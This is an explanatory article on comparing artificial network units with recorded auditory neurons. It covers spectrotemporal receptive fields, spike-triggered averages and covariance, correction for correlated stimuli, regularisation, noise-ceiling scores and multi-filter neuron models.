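# Comparing network units with recorded neurons by receptive field and selectivity

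## Neurons, network units and what it means to compare their tuning

Sensory nerve cells, or neurons, respond to some stimuli and not to others. A neuron in the hearing pathway may fire strongly when a high note begins and hardly at all during a steady hum. Physiologists call this selectivity the neuron's tuning, meaning how its response depends on the properties of the stimulus. The small computing elements, or units, that make up an artificial neural network trained on recorded sounds or images are selective too. A researcher can test a unit much as a physiologist tests a neuron, by estimating what it responds to and computing how selective it is, and then compare the results with recordings from animals. Most of the tools for this come from the physiology of hearing.

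### Neurons and the auditory pathway

A neuron signals with spikes, brief electrical pulses of nearly constant size, so physiologists count them. The firing rate is the number of spikes per second, usually averaged over several presentations of the same sound because a neuron rarely fires exactly the same way twice. This rate leaves out the timing of individual spikes. Quimby, Wei and colleagues (2023) explain in *Signal processing and stimulation potential within the ascending auditory pathway* that firing rate in the auditory nerve carries information about a sound's intensity, while for frequencies below about 3 kHz the spikes also keep step with the individual cycles of the sound wave.

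Sound enters the auditory system through the cochlea, the coiled organ of the inner ear, which sorts it by frequency, with high frequencies acting at one end of the coil and low frequencies at the other. The auditory nerve carries the signal to the brainstem. There it passes through the cochlear nucleus and the superior olivary complex, where input from the two ears first meets. It then goes to the inferior colliculus in the midbrain, the medial geniculate body in the thalamus, and finally the auditory cortex. The ordering by frequency is preserved up to the cortex, but tuning changes along the way. Many neurons in the inferior colliculus combine a broad range of frequencies and are inhibited by frequency bands on either side, and some cortical neurons have several preferred frequencies.

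*The functional anatomy of central auditory processing* stresses that, unlike in vision, every nucleus along the auditory pathway does significant processing. King, Teki and Willmore (2018), in *Recent advances in understanding the auditory cortex*, note that many properties of neurons in the primary auditory cortex are strikingly similar to those of neurons below it. A network unit that resembles a cortical neuron may therefore resemble a midbrain neuron just as closely, so a researcher who matches a unit to one station has to show that the others fit less well.

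### Units, activations and cochleagrams

A unit multiplies each of its input numbers by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed curve. The result is its activation. Units are arranged in layers, and each layer takes its input from the one before. A unit's tuning results from training and is not set by hand. Training adjusts the weights over many examples to make the network better at a task, such as naming a spoken word or rebuilding a sound from a few active units.

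Comparisons treat a unit's activation as the equivalent of a neuron's firing rate, which is convenient but only approximate. Most units don't produce spikes, and most give exactly the same activation each time they receive the same input, so repeating an input adds no information. The experimenter can also record every unit for as long as necessary, whereas a physiologist has only a few hours to record the cells the electrode reaches.

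Networks for sound often receive a cochleagram, which shows sound energy by frequency and time, instead of the raw waveform. Młynarski and McDermott (2017), in *Learning Mid-Level Auditory Codes from Natural Sound Statistics*, used a typical method. They passed each sound through 65 filters that imitate the cochlea, with centre frequencies from 200 Hz to 8 kHz, and measured the slowly varying strength of each filter's output. They raised that strength to the power 0.3 to imitate the ear's compression of loud sounds (a thousandfold increase shrinks to about eightfold), and sampled it 320 times a second. The resulting grid has 65 rows and a new column about every 3 milliseconds. It is a coarse substitute for the auditory nerve, because 320 samples a second are too few to preserve the individual cycles of most audible sounds. A network that receives this input cannot reproduce any tuning that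 depends on those cycles.

### Tuning and receptive fields

Kriegeskorte and Wei (2021), in *Neural tuning and representational geometry*, compare a tuned neuron to a radio set to one station. A tuning curve plots the neuron's average response against one property of the stimulus, such as frequency, and is often bell-shaped, with its peak at the preferred value. Kriegeskorte and Wei caution that a neuron with a bell-shaped curve can respond equally to two stimuli on opposite sides of the peak, so its response alone cannot distinguish them. They also caution that a tuning curve describes a neuron's responses but not the mechanism that produces them, and that treating it as the mechanism overlooks the effects of recent stimulation and the rest of the network.

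A receptive field here means the pattern of stimulation that raises or lowers a cell's response. Engineers also use the term for the region of the input whose connections reach a unit, but that region describes the unit's wiring and does not show which stimuli the unit responds to most strongly. For example, a neuron might be excited by energy near 3 kHz that arrived about 10 milliseconds earlier and inhibited by energy in the same band that arrived about 20 milliseconds earlier. On a plot of frequency against time before the present, its receptive field would have an excitatory patch and, a little further into the past, an inhibitory one.

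The picture shows a neuron that marks the onset of sound in one narrow band. When a 3 kHz tone begins, it reaches the excitatory patch first and the neuron fires. Ten milliseconds later the tone fills both patches, the two effects cancel, and firing returns to its earlier level. When the tone stops, only the inhibitory patch is still full, and firing dips. A 1 kHz tone has no effect at any time. Cells of roughly this kind exist. *Sparse Codes for Speech Predict Spectrotemporal Receptive Fields in the Inferior Colliculus* reproduces recordings from the gerbil midbrain that show the same order of suppression and then excitation. The formal version of the picture is the spectrotemporal receptive field, or STRF, a grid of weights that best accounts for the response when used as a linear filter on the sound.

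### The comparison in four steps

Imagine now a unit in the second model layer of a network trained to recognise spoken words. Nobody knows what it responds to.

The researcher first presents stimuli. Twenty minutes of sound, cut into columns at the rate given above, yield 384,000 activations of the unit, each paired with the stretch of cochleagram that led up to it. King and colleagues report that STRFs estimated with synthetic sounds differ from those estimated with natural ones, so the choice of sounds matters. If the physiologist played noise to the animal and the modeller plays speech to the network, some of the difference between neuron and unit will come from the stimuli.

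The simplest estimate of a neuron's receptive field is the spike-triggered average, the mean of the stimulus segments that came just before its spikes. For a network unit, each segment can be weighted by the activation that followed. The unit's average might show an excitatory patch at 3 kHz and 10 milliseconds and an inhibitory one at 20 milliseconds, just as for the neuron above. The method also works with stimuli other than sound. *Hierarchical temporal receptive windows and zero-shot timescale generalization* (2026) uses spike-triggered averages to find which letter, word or sentence most strongly drives each unit in a four-layer network. The study removed the network's final nonlinear step so that the averages could be read as linear receptive fields.

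The third step reduces each picture to summary numbers, because hundreds of pictures are hard to compare directly. For neurons in the cat's auditory cortex, *Columnar Connectivity and Laminar Processing in Cat Primary Auditory Cortex* measures the preferred frequency, the sharpness of tuning, the delay of the strongest excitation, and the shares of the grid that are excitatory and inhibitory. The imaginary unit has a preferred frequency of 3 kHz and a delay of 10 milliseconds. If its excitatory patch runs from 2.5 to 3.5 kHz, its sharpness (preferred frequency divided by bandwidth) is 3. Because its excitation and inhibition lie 10 milliseconds apart, it responds best to a sound that rises and falls once every 20 milliseconds, a modulation rate of 50 cycles per second.

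None of these numbers measures how selectively the unit responds to its pattern. Two units can share a receptive field even if one responds only to close matches and the other also responds to many other stimuli. Researchers quantify this selectivity using measures such as the feature selectivity index, which runs from 0 for random firing to 1 for perfect selectivity.

The next step is to compare these numbers with recordings. Comparing whole populations is more informative than looking for the single neuron whose receptive field is most like a unit's, because with a thousand units and a few hundred neurons some pairs will look alike by chance. A population comparison sets the distribution of each number across a model layer against its distribution across the neurons of one station. *A hierarchical sparse coding model predicts acoustic feature encoding* does this with model units and the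 cat's inferior colliculus. If recorded midbrain neurons cluster around 50 cycles per second and cortical ones lie well below, and if most units in the second model layer behave like the imaginary one, that layer resembles the midbrain in this respect, though it may still differ in bandwidth or selectivity.

### Origins in models of natural images

Researchers were comparing network units with recorded neurons before deep learning. In the late 1980s, Zipser trained a small network on a spatial location task. Its hidden units, those between input and output, developed visual receptive fields and responses to eye position much like those of neurons in the parietal cortex. Compared with Richard Andersen's recordings, the units accounted in considerable detail for about half the neurons in the area. Physiologists had previously thought these responses were too complex to have such a simple origin.

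The work that set the pattern came from vision in the following decade. Simple cells in the primary visual cortex respond to edges or bars at one place, one orientation and one scale, and Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, asked whether the statistics of natural scenes could account for that. Their model describes a small image patch as a weighted sum of basis patterns,

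$$I(x,y)=\sum_i a_i\,\phi_i(x,y),$$

where $\phi_i$ is a pattern and $a_i$ says how strongly it is present. Training lowers a cost with two parts, the error in rebuilding the patch and a penalty for spreading activity over many patterns at once. The second part makes the code sparse: a few active units describe each image.

Olshausen and Field trained 192 such patterns on patches of 16 by 16 pixels from ten photographs of the American northwest. Nearly all the patterns became localised, oriented and limited to a band of scales. Olshausen and Field then mapped each unit's response to small spots at every position, as a physiologist would. The average bandwidth was 1.1 octaves, against about 1.5 in simple cells, and the average ratio of length to width was 1.3, against about 2. They called these values reasonably similar. Their contrast with principal component analysis is perhaps more persuasive.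 That method finds the directions of greatest variance in the same kind of images, and the patterns it produces mostly resemble no known cortical receptive field, so the result depends on the training objective as well as on natural images.

Van Hateren and van der Schaaf (1998), in *Independent component filters of natural images compared with simple cells*, compared whole distributions because populations with the same average can still differ. They used 4,212 photographs and a related method, independent component analysis, which seeks filters whose outputs are as statistically independent as possible. The filters matched published measurements of macaque simple cells in bandwidth for scale, bandwidth for orientation, receptive field length, and the ratio of length to width. They matched in the sense that a statistical test failed to tell the distributions apart, which is weaker than showing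 that they are the same. For length, the test compared only the shapes of the distributions, because they had stretched the length scale to fit.

The filters matched the neurons poorly on a fifth property, preferred scale. The neurons' preferred scales ranged from coarse to fine, while the filters' clustered near the finest scale that the pixel grid allowed. Van Hateren and van der Schaaf suspected that the mismatch arose because their analysis left out time, since a preliminary analysis of video produced many coarse filters. Researchers soon applied the approach to hearing, replacing photographs with cochleagrams or spectrograms and spatial receptive fields with STRFs.

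### What a match may be used to claim

People who report that units match neurons may mean quite different things, and evidence for one claim can be weak evidence for another.

They may mean that the model predicts neurons. The direct test is to fit a relation between units and neurons on some stimuli and check it on others. Networks trained to recognise images passed this test with recordings from monkeys, and the psychologist Katharina Dobs told The Transmitter that they were the first models able to predict neural responses. Similar tuning supports this claim only indirectly. A neuron and a unit with identical STRFs can still respond differently to the same sound when their responses depart from a linear filter. Olshausen and Field did not predict the response of any particular neuron, and their argument did not require it.

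One reason to compare the tuning of network units and neurons is to learn why neurons are tuned as they are. If a network trained for a certain goal develops tuning that nobody built in, and the brain has the same tuning, then perhaps the brain has it because it serves the same goal. Kanwisher, Khosla and Dobs (2023), in *Using artificial neural networks to ask ‘why’ questions of minds and brains*, defend this use of networks optimised for human-like tasks. However, several goals may lead to the same tuning. Sparseness and statistical independence, which are closely related, both yield filters like simple cells, so a match in bandwidth cannot distinguish between them. Deciding between rival models requires a property on which they differ, such as the shape of receptive fields in time. King and colleagues report that sparse coding models tend to produce receptive fields that are symmetrical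 in time, whereas those of cortical neurons favour the recent past, as do those of networks trained to predict what comes next.

Thompson, in *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence*, traces much of the controversy over network models of the brain to disagreement about what counts as progress in neuroscience. When a unit's tuning matches a neuron's, for example, someone who wants predictions and someone who wants explanations can disagree about whether the match has taught us anything.

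The remaining claim is that the unit represents a certain feature, such as the onset of sound at 3 kHz. This claim is about the network, and one could make it without recording from any animal. The match supports it by analogy with a neuron whose role physiologists think they know. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, sort the evidence for such claims into four kinds. A response is *sensitive* to a feature if it carries information about that feature, and *specific* if most of its variation goes with that feature. It is *invariant* if it stays the same when other features change, and *functional* if later processing uses the information.

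A receptive field is mainly evidence about sensitivity, and even there it can mislead. Pohl and colleagues give the example of a set of apples in which the red ones are ripe and the green ones are not. A response to colour will look like a response to ripeness until someone tests apples that are ripe and green. The same problem arises for the imaginary unit if, in the speech used to test it, energy near 3 kHz mostly begins with the consonant "t". The unit might then be responding to the onset or to the consonant, and only sounds that separate the two, such as a bare 3 kHz tone or a "t" with that band filtered out, can show which. The receptive field also does not show whether the rest of the network uses the unit's activation.

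According to *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), "feature" in AI interpretability research can mean a direction in the space of activations, a component of a circuit or, most often now, an element of a dictionary that a second network learns from the activations of the network under study. Each unit in the network under study may contribute to many such elements, so a receptive field measured for one unit need not be the receptive field of any of them.

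## Estimating the spectrotemporal receptive field of a neuron

A physiologist estimates a neuron's STRF from a record of the sound played and a record of when the neuron fired. The basic method is averaging, but the average reflects regularities in the sound as well as the neuron's tuning. A physiologist who does not correct for these regularities can attribute to the neuron tuning it does not have.

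### The filter and the firing-rate curve

An STRF holds one weight for every combination of frequency channel and delay. To predict the firing rate at time $t$, one multiplies the sound energy in each channel at each delay by its weight and adds up the products:

$$\hat r(t)=r_0+\sum_{i=0}^{N-1}\sum_{j=1}^{M}k_{ij}\,s_j(t-i).$$

Here $s_j(t-i)$ is the energy in channel $j$ of the cochleagram $i$ time steps before time $t$, relative to that channel's mean. Its weight is $k_{ij}$, and $r_0$ is the neuron's mean rate. In *Network Receptive Field Modeling Reveals Extensive Integration and Multi-feature Selectivity*, Harper, Schoppe and colleagues (2016) used 34 channels and 20 delays of 5 milliseconds for neurons in the ferret's auditory cortex, which makes 680 weights per neuron. If we put all the energies in a vector $\mathbf{s}(t)$ and the weights, in the same order, in a vector $\mathbf{k}$,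 the double sum is the inner product $\mathbf{k}^{\mathsf T}\mathbf{s}(t)$.

The prediction can come out negative, which a firing rate cannot. Neurons also tend to have a threshold below which they stay silent and a maximum rate that they cannot exceed. The linear-nonlinear model allows for both by passing the filter's output through a fixed curve $f$:

$$\hat r(t)=f\big(\mathbf{k}^{\mathsf T}\mathbf{s}(t)\big).$$

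The curve is memoryless, and nothing in the model depends on the animal's state. *Models of Neuronal Stimulus-Response Functions* (Meyer, Williamson and colleagues, 2017) therefore treats such models, like tuning curves, as descriptions of responses and not of mechanisms. Many versions also assume that spikes are independent of one another once the stimulus has set the rate. This is only roughly true, because a neuron cannot fire again for about a millisecond after a spike.

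Once the filter is known, $f$ comes from counting. Atencio and Schreiner (2012), in *Spectrotemporal Processing in Spectral Tuning Modules of Cat Primary Auditory Cortex*, computed the filter's output $x$ for every stimulus segment that preceded a spike, and again for a large number of segments chosen at random. The ratio of the two distributions gives the curve,

$$f(x)=\bar r\,\frac{p(x\mid \text{spike})}{p(x)},$$

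where $\bar r$ is the mean firing rate. Suppose that the output exceeds two standard deviations in 2% of all segments but in 20% of those that preceded a spike. The neuron then fires at ten times its mean rate, on average, for segments in that range.

### From the spike-triggered average to the filter

The weights come from the spike-triggered average. To see how the two are related, take a purely linear neuron, multiply its response by the stimulus and average over time (the angle brackets below). The constant $r_0$ drops out because the stimulus has a mean of zero, which leaves

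$$\langle \mathbf{s}\,r\rangle=\langle \mathbf{s}\,\mathbf{s}^{\mathsf T}\rangle\,\mathbf{k}=C\,\mathbf{k}.$$

The matrix $C$ is the covariance of the stimulus. Each entry measures how strongly the energy at one frequency and delay rises and falls with the energy at another. The left side is the sum of all the segments that preceded spikes, divided by the number of time steps. Dividing by the number of spikes instead gives the spike-triggered average, which is therefore proportional to $C\mathbf{k}$. For white noise, in which all channels and moments vary independently and by the same amount, $C$ only rescales the filter, so the average has the filter's shape. Using this average to estimate the filter is the classic method of reverse correlation, which de Boer and Kuyper applied to the auditory nerve in 1968.

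A nonlinear curve might seem to spoil the result. It does not, provided that the stimulus values follow a Gaussian distribution and the neuron has only one filter. In that case

$$\langle \mathbf{s}\,f(\mathbf{k}^{\mathsf T}\mathbf{s})\rangle=C\,\mathbf{k}\,\langle f'(\mathbf{k}^{\mathsf T}\mathbf{s})\rangle,$$

and the last factor is a single number, the average slope of $f$, which changes the size of the estimate but not its shape. Meyer and colleagues give a geometric reason. Picture each stimulus as a point in a space with one axis per weight, and suppose that the cloud of points is equally spread in every direction. All the points with the same filter output produce the same expected response, and they lie symmetrically around the line along which the filter points. When one averages them, their sideways parts cancel and only the part along the filter remains. Correlations stretch the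 cloud, and multiplying by $C^{-1}$ undoes the stretching.

By the same argument, the method fails if $f$ is symmetric, so that the neuron fires as much for a drop in energy as for an equal rise. The average slope is then zero, and so is the spike-triggered average, however strongly the sound drives the neuron. If the neuron has several filters, the average is a blend of them. Schwartz, Pillow and colleagues add in *Spike-triggered neural characterization* that even a modest departure from a symmetric cloud of stimuli can bias the estimate, and that more data does not remove the bias. In one of their simulations, the stimulus values were independent but uniformly distributed, which made the cloud a square instead of a disc, and the average was biased towards a corner of the square.

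### Two correlated channels

The effect of correlation is easiest to see with a cochleagram of only two channels and no delays. Let each channel have a variance of 1 and let the two have a correlation of 0.8, as neighbouring frequency bands of speech might. The neuron responds only to the first channel, so its true filter is $(1,0)$. The spike-triggered average is then proportional to

$$C\mathbf{k}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.8\\0.8&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\0.8\end{pmatrix}.$$

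The neuron looks almost as strongly tuned to the second channel as to the first, simply because the second channel is usually loud when the first one is. Multiplying by the inverse covariance removes the false tuning:

$$C^{-1}\begin{pmatrix}1\\0.8\end{pmatrix}=\frac{1}{0.36}\begin{pmatrix}1&-0.8\\-0.8&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\0.8\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}.$$

This correction can make the estimate inaccurate when the recording is short. The two channels mostly move together, so the stimulus has a variance of 1.8 along the direction $(1,1)$ but only 0.2 along $(1,-1)$, where one channel rises as the other falls. Multiplying by the inverse covariance divides the average's component along each direction by the variance in that direction. If the recording yields $(1.05, 0.75)$ instead of $(1, 0.8)$, the error is $(0.05,-0.05)$, which lies along $(1,-1)$. Dividing by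 0.2 enlarges it to $(0.25,-0.25)$. The corrected filter is then $(1.25,-0.25)$, which wrongly shows inhibition from a channel that has no effect on the neuron. An error of the same size along $(1,1)$ would shrink to about $(0.03, 0.03)$.

(In practice the raw average is also less noisy along the weak direction. If the neuron's noise does not depend on the stimulus, that reduces the difference from ninefold to threefold.)

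A real cochleagram has hundreds of such directions, and natural sounds hardly vary along some of them. Dividing by a variance close to zero would fill the STRF with noise, so physiologists restrain the division, which statisticians call regularisation. One common form, ridge regression, adds a constant $\lambda$ to every variance. *Matching Pursuit Analysis of Auditory Receptive Fields' Spectro-Temporal Properties* uses it in the form

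$$\hat{\mathbf{k}}\propto(C+\lambda I)^{-1}\langle \mathbf{s}\,r\rangle .$$

With $\lambda=0.2$ in the two-channel example, the weak direction amplifies error only five times as much as the strong one, but the estimate from perfect data becomes $(0.7,0.2)$, so some of the false tuning returns. A harsher method discards the weak direction, which makes the estimate $(0.5,0.5)$, and the neuron appears equally tuned to both channels. Regularisation always involves a compromise between noise and false tuning.

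In *Estimating spatio-temporal receptive fields of auditory and visual neurons*, Theunissen, David and colleagues (2001) used the discarding method and chose the cut-off that best predicted responses kept out of the fit. They first tested it on a simulated neuron whose filter they copied from a real neuron in the zebra finch forebrain. They generated its spikes for birdsong, tone pips, speech and white noise. The uncorrected average had the shape of the true filter only for white noise, but correcting it with the full covariance matrix recovered the filter well for the other sounds.

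A second simulated neuron responded to a single point in frequency and time. Its estimated STRF was blurred for song, tone pips and speech, because an STRF can only be as detailed as the sounds used to measure it, and these sounds have too little energy at the fast and fine modulations needed to locate a point.

In recordings from a neuron in a primate's visual cortex, tested with natural movies, the uncorrected average predicted new responses with a correlation of 0.48. A simpler correction, which assumes that the correlation between two points depends only on their separation, raised this to 0.67, and the full correction raised it to 0.84.

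### Ripples and natural sounds

White noise would be simpler to use because it is uncorrelated, but many cortical neurons respond to it only weakly. Many laboratories therefore use a dynamic moving ripple, a synthetic sound with modulations like those of natural sounds but without their lasting correlations. Escabi and Schreiner (2002) used it and a related sound, ripple noise, to study the inferior colliculus. A linear neuron should give the same STRF for both sounds, so a difference between the two STRFs is a sign of nonlinearity.

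In the version that Atencio and Schreiner played to cats, about 50 tones per octave fill the range from 500 Hz to 20 or 40 kHz. Bands of louder and softer sound drift up or down through this range. Their spacing varies between 0 and 4 peaks per octave, and their speed between 0 and 40 cycles per second in either direction. Both change randomly and independently over 15 or 20 minutes.

At any one moment a ripple is highly regular, so the energy in one channel is a good predictor of the energy in neighbouring channels. But the pattern keeps changing, and these correlations average out over the whole recording. *Stimulus dependent transformations between synaptic and spiking receptive fields in auditory cortex* therefore describes the ripple as globally uncorrelated. If the neuron is linear, its spike-triggered average needs no correction for stimulus correlations. The average may still give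 the wrong filter for a nonlinear neuron, because the ripple is not Gaussian noise.

Natural sounds often give a different STRF than synthetic sounds do for the same neuron, even after correction. Theunissen, Sen and Doupe reported such differences in songbirds in 2000. In 2001, Theunissen and colleagues compared song with tone pips designed to match its power spectrum and the durations of its sounds and gaps. The STRFs of their seven forebrain neurons still differed, which they attributed to nonlinear responses such as adaptation. They warn that two sets of sounds may cover different ranges of modulation, which would make the STRFs differ even if the neurons responded linearly.

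Laudanski, Edeline and Huetz (2012), in *Differences between Spectro-Temporal Receptive Fields Derived from Artificial and Natural Stimuli*, addressed that worry more directly. They matched ripples and animal calls in spectral content, average power and modulation, then played them to guinea pigs while recording neurons in the auditory cortex. Ripples gave a significant STRF for 68% of the neurons, and calls for 62%. For many neurons, the preferred frequency, delay, bandwidth and overall shape differed between the two kinds of sound by more than simulations of linear neurons predicted.

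Part of the difference comes from the estimation method. *A Generalized Linear Model for Estimating Spectrotemporal Receptive Fields* compared the corrected average with a model that includes a nonlinear curve, the neuron's recent spikes and a preference for filters with few nonzero weights. This model predicted responses better, and its STRFs for song and noise were more alike. In some neurons, bias in the corrected average accounted for the apparent effect of the stimulus on the STRF.

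### Tuning that the nonlinearity creates

Removing correlations is not enough when the neuron is nonlinear, because two channels can be uncorrelated and still depend on each other. For example, suppose the energy of channel 1, relative to its mean, is $-1$, $0$ or $1$ equally often. Channel 2, also relative to its mean, is at $1$ when channel 1 is at $-1$ or $1$, and at $-2$ when channel 1 is at $0$. Their correlation is zero because channel 2 has the same value when channel 1 is at $-1$ as when it is at $1$.

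A linear neuron that responds only to channel 1, with 0, 1 or 2 spikes for the three levels, has a spike-triggered average of $(0.67, 0)$ and so shows no tuning to channel 2. If the neuron instead has a threshold, and fires one spike when channel 1 is at $1$ and none otherwise, channel 2 is also at $1$ each time the neuron fires, and the average is $(1,1)$. Dividing by the variances, 0.67 and 2, still leaves channel 2 with a third of channel 1's weight, though channel 2 has no effect on the neuron.

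The false weight can also change sign. Suppose a second sound reverses channel 2, so that it is at $-1$ when channel 1 is extreme and at $2$ when channel 1 is at $0$. The covariance matrix stays the same, but the neuron now appears to receive inhibition from channel 2. A physiologist who compared the two STRFs might conclude that the neuron had adapted to the new sound, even though it followed the same rule for both sounds. A change in STRF between ripples and natural sounds therefore does not by itself establish adaptation, although adaptation may well occur.

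Stimuli whose level varies independently at every frequency and moment avoid such false weights. Random chords, made of short tone pulses with independently chosen times, frequencies and levels, come close to this independence. Even then, an STRF is a conservative estimate of a nonlinear neuron's receptive field, because it can miss parts of the sound that influence the neuron only in combination with other parts or without changing its average response.

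### Scoring an STRF against the neuron's noise

The usual test of an STRF is to predict the neuron's response to sounds left out of the fit. No model can predict that response perfectly, because it varies between repeats of the same sound. A useful score therefore compares the prediction's accuracy with the best that any model could achieve.

Sahani and Linden, in *How Linear are Auditory Cortical Responses?*, derived this ceiling from repeated presentations. Let power mean the average squared deviation of the response from its mean over time. The power of a single response is the signal power, which the stimulus determines, plus the noise power. Averaging $n$ responses leaves the signal as it is but divides the noise power by $n$. From the power of the averaged response, $P(\bar r)$, and the average power of the single responses, $\overline{P(r)}$, one can therefore solve for the signal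 power:

$$P_{\text{signal}}=\frac{n\,P(\bar r)-\overline{P(r)}}{n-1}.$$

Suppose that 20 repeats give an average single-response power of 1.0 and that the averaged response has a power of 0.24. The signal power is $(20\times0.24-1.0)/19=0.2$. A perfect model would then account for 20% of the power of a single response, so a model that accounts for 8% has captured 40% of the signal power.

Sahani and Linden applied this to 205 recordings from the primary auditory cortex of mice and rats, which heard random chords 10 or 20 times. They analysed the 92 recordings whose signal power was clearly above zero. Noise raises an STRF's score on the data used to fit it, because the STRF partly fits the noise, and lowers its score on new data, because the noise distorts the weights. They computed both scores and extrapolated across the recordings to a noise level of zero. On average, the best possible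 linear STRF captured between 18% and 40% of the signal power. The same analysis of simulated neurons that were linear except for a cut-off at zero gave nearly 100%, so the method does not explain the low figures. Adding a nonlinear curve after the filter raised the score by only about 3 percentage points.

A related score is the normalised correlation, which is the correlation between the predicted and actual responses after allowing for variation between repeats. Harper and colleagues recorded 76 neurons in the ferret's auditory cortex while playing natural sounds. The mean normalised correlation was 0.60 for the linear STRF and 0.67 for the linear-nonlinear model. Squaring these values gives roughly the share of predictable variance each model explains, about 36% and 45%. The linear figure is near the top of Sahani and Linden's range, but the comparison is loose because the species and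 sounds differ and a correlation is unaffected by errors in the overall size of the predicted response.

Uncorrected correlations are even harder to compare. Theunissen and colleagues point out that wider time bins produce higher correlations. The results also depend on which neurons are included. *Sodium salicylate improves detection of amplitude-modulated sound in mice* kept only responses whose signal power was at least twice the noise power, a much stricter rule than Sahani and Linden's.

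A typical cortical STRF thus leaves more than half of the predictable response unexplained. Its peak may still be at the right frequency and delay, because the score measures only how much of the response the filter accounts for.

### Neurons with several filters

One reason for the shortfall is that many cortical neurons respond to more than one pattern. An early method for finding several filters, spike-triggered covariance, compares the spread of the stimuli that precede spikes with the spread of all stimuli. It computes

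$$C_{\text{spike}}=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{m=1}^{n}\big(\mathbf{s}(t_m)-\mathbf{a}\big)\big(\mathbf{s}(t_m)-\mathbf{a}\big)^{\mathsf T},$$

where $n$ is the number of spikes, $t_m$ the time of the $m$-th spike and $\mathbf{a}$ the spike-triggered average. Directions in which this spread differs from the spread of the whole stimulus set are candidate filters. For example, a neuron whose rate is the square of its filter's output has a spike-triggered average of zero, but with Gaussian stimuli of variance 1 the segments before its spikes have a variance of 3 along the filter. Where the spread before spikes is smaller than usual, strong stimuli of either sign tend to suppress firing.

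The method needs Gaussian stimuli, which is a stricter condition than the symmetry the average needs. When Schwartz and colleagues replaced Gaussian stimuli with binary ones in a simulation, they found four suppressive filters, two of which were artefacts. The method also needs many spikes. Schwartz and colleagues cite a rule of thumb from visual cortex of at least 100 spikes per stimulus dimension, which would mean at least 68,000 spikes for an STRF with 680 weights.

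Even a perfect analysis finds only the space that the individual filters span, rather than the filters themselves. This space contains all the patterns one can make by adding the filters in different proportions, and the analysis describes it with a set of filters at right angles to one another. Schwartz and colleagues simulated a visual neuron that summed the rectified and squared outputs of four oriented filters. The spike-triggered average had a centre and a surround but no orientation, unlike any of the four filters. A physiologist who compared only that average with other cells would have misclassified the neuron.

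A different approach, known as maximally informative dimensions, allows natural sounds. It searches for the direction $\mathbf{v}$ along which the stimuli before spikes differ most from all stimuli, measured by

$$I(\mathbf{v})=\int p(x\mid\text{spike})\,\log_2\frac{p(x\mid\text{spike})}{p(x)}\,dx,\qquad x=\mathbf{v}^{\mathsf T}\mathbf{s}.$$

The method does not need a Gaussian stimulus, because $p(x)$ already reflects the correlations in the sound. *Discriminative Learning of Receptive Fields from Responses to Non-Gaussian Stimulus Ensembles* tested it on 38 recordings made with complexes of frequency sweeps. The method and two others that allow for a nonlinear curve predicted responses better than the plain average, the corrected average and ridge regression did.

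The method is difficult to extend to several filters. Researchers usually estimate the two distributions with histograms, and Meyer and colleagues calculate that four filters with 25 bins each would need 390,625 bins, far more than a recording can fill. They also caution that the search can stop at a direction that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall.

Atencio et al. (2012), in *Receptive field dimensionality*, used spike-triggered methods to compare the inferior colliculus with the auditory cortex and concluded that neurons with several filters emerge only beyond the midbrain. If so, a single STRF describes a midbrain neuron more fully than it does a cortical one, and a comparison that uses only STRFs will miss part of what changes between midbrain and cortex.

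Natural sounds give a similar picture of the cortex. Lu, Ang and colleagues (2023), in *Composite receptive fields in the mouse auditory cortex*, played ultrasonic mouse calls and starling songs, shifted up in pitch to suit the mouse, and found that neurons had several excitatory and inhibitory features. They used a model in which the probability of a spike is

$$P(\text{spike}\mid\mathbf{s})=\frac{1}{1+\exp\!\big(a+\mathbf{h}^{\mathsf T}\mathbf{s}+\mathbf{s}^{\mathsf T}J\,\mathbf{s}\big)},$$

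with the number $a$, the filter $\mathbf{h}$ and the matrix $J$ chosen to reproduce the neuron's mean rate, spike-triggered average and spike-triggered covariance. The matrix covers every pair of points in the cochleagram, and its main axes give the features. Under these constraints the model is otherwise as random as possible, hence its name, maximum noise entropy.

The estimated number of features should be treated with some caution because $J$ has many more parameters than there were time bins in the stimulus. With 32 channels and 12 delays, $J$ has 73,920 separate entries. The longest stimulus lasted three and a half minutes, or 14,000 time bins, although the mice heard it at least ten times. The estimate therefore depends on how strongly the fitting procedure constrains the parameters. Lu and colleagues also found that it depends on whether the sound matters to the animal, so the number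 is not a fixed property of the neuron.

Harper and colleagues took another route and fitted a small artificial network to each neuron, which they call a network receptive field. Unlike the networks in the previous section, it does not learn a task. Its only purpose is to predict one neuron's firing. Up to 20 hidden units each apply their own filter and curve to the cochleagram, and an output unit combines the results:

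$$\hat r(t)=g\Big(b+\sum_{n=1}^{20}w_n\,f\big(\mathbf{k}_n^{\mathsf T}\mathbf{s}(t)+b_n\big)\Big).$$

The fit penalises the summed size of all the weights, so the weights of hidden units that contribute nothing shrink to nearly zero. For each neuron, between one and seven hidden units contributed at least 5% of the total variance of the hidden units' outputs. The mean normalised correlation rose from 0.67 for the linear-nonlinear model to 0.73 for the network, and 70 of the 76 neurons improved. Most of the gain came from peaks of firing, where the mean squared error fell by 27%. Harper and colleagues scored both models on sounds kept out of the fit, so the gain is not just a result of having more weights.

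The surviving filters also covered a wider range of frequencies and delays than the ordinary STRFs, which were often little more than a point of excitation followed by weak inhibition. In some neurons, two patterns had to occur together to produce strong firing. An STRF cannot capture this because it adds the effects of the two patterns, so it predicts a moderate response to either one alone.

The ferret count is the number of filters with separate curves after a penalty for size, while the mouse count is the number of perpendicular axes of a matrix. In both studies, many cortical neurons needed several filters, but because the counts measure different things, comparing them cannot show whether ferrets and mice differ.

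### Filters on a model of an earlier cortical area

Mukherjee, Babadi and Shamma (2025), in *Sparse high-dimensional decomposition of non-primary auditory cortical receptive fields*, studied a secondary area of the ferret's auditory cortex that receives input from the primary area. They replaced the filter's usual input, a cochleagram, with the outputs of a standard simulation of the primary cortex, in which each channel responds best to a certain modulation rate and bandwidth. A greedy procedure then picked the few outputs that best accounted for the neuron's spikes, also allowing for its recent firing.

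They used 24 spoken sentences and 24 synthetic ripple sounds to fit 31 secondary neurons, and tested the fits on six further sounds of each kind. The new model predicted responses to speech better than an ordinary STRF. It had no such advantage for neurons in the primary area, as one would expect if secondary neurons combine the outputs of primary ones.

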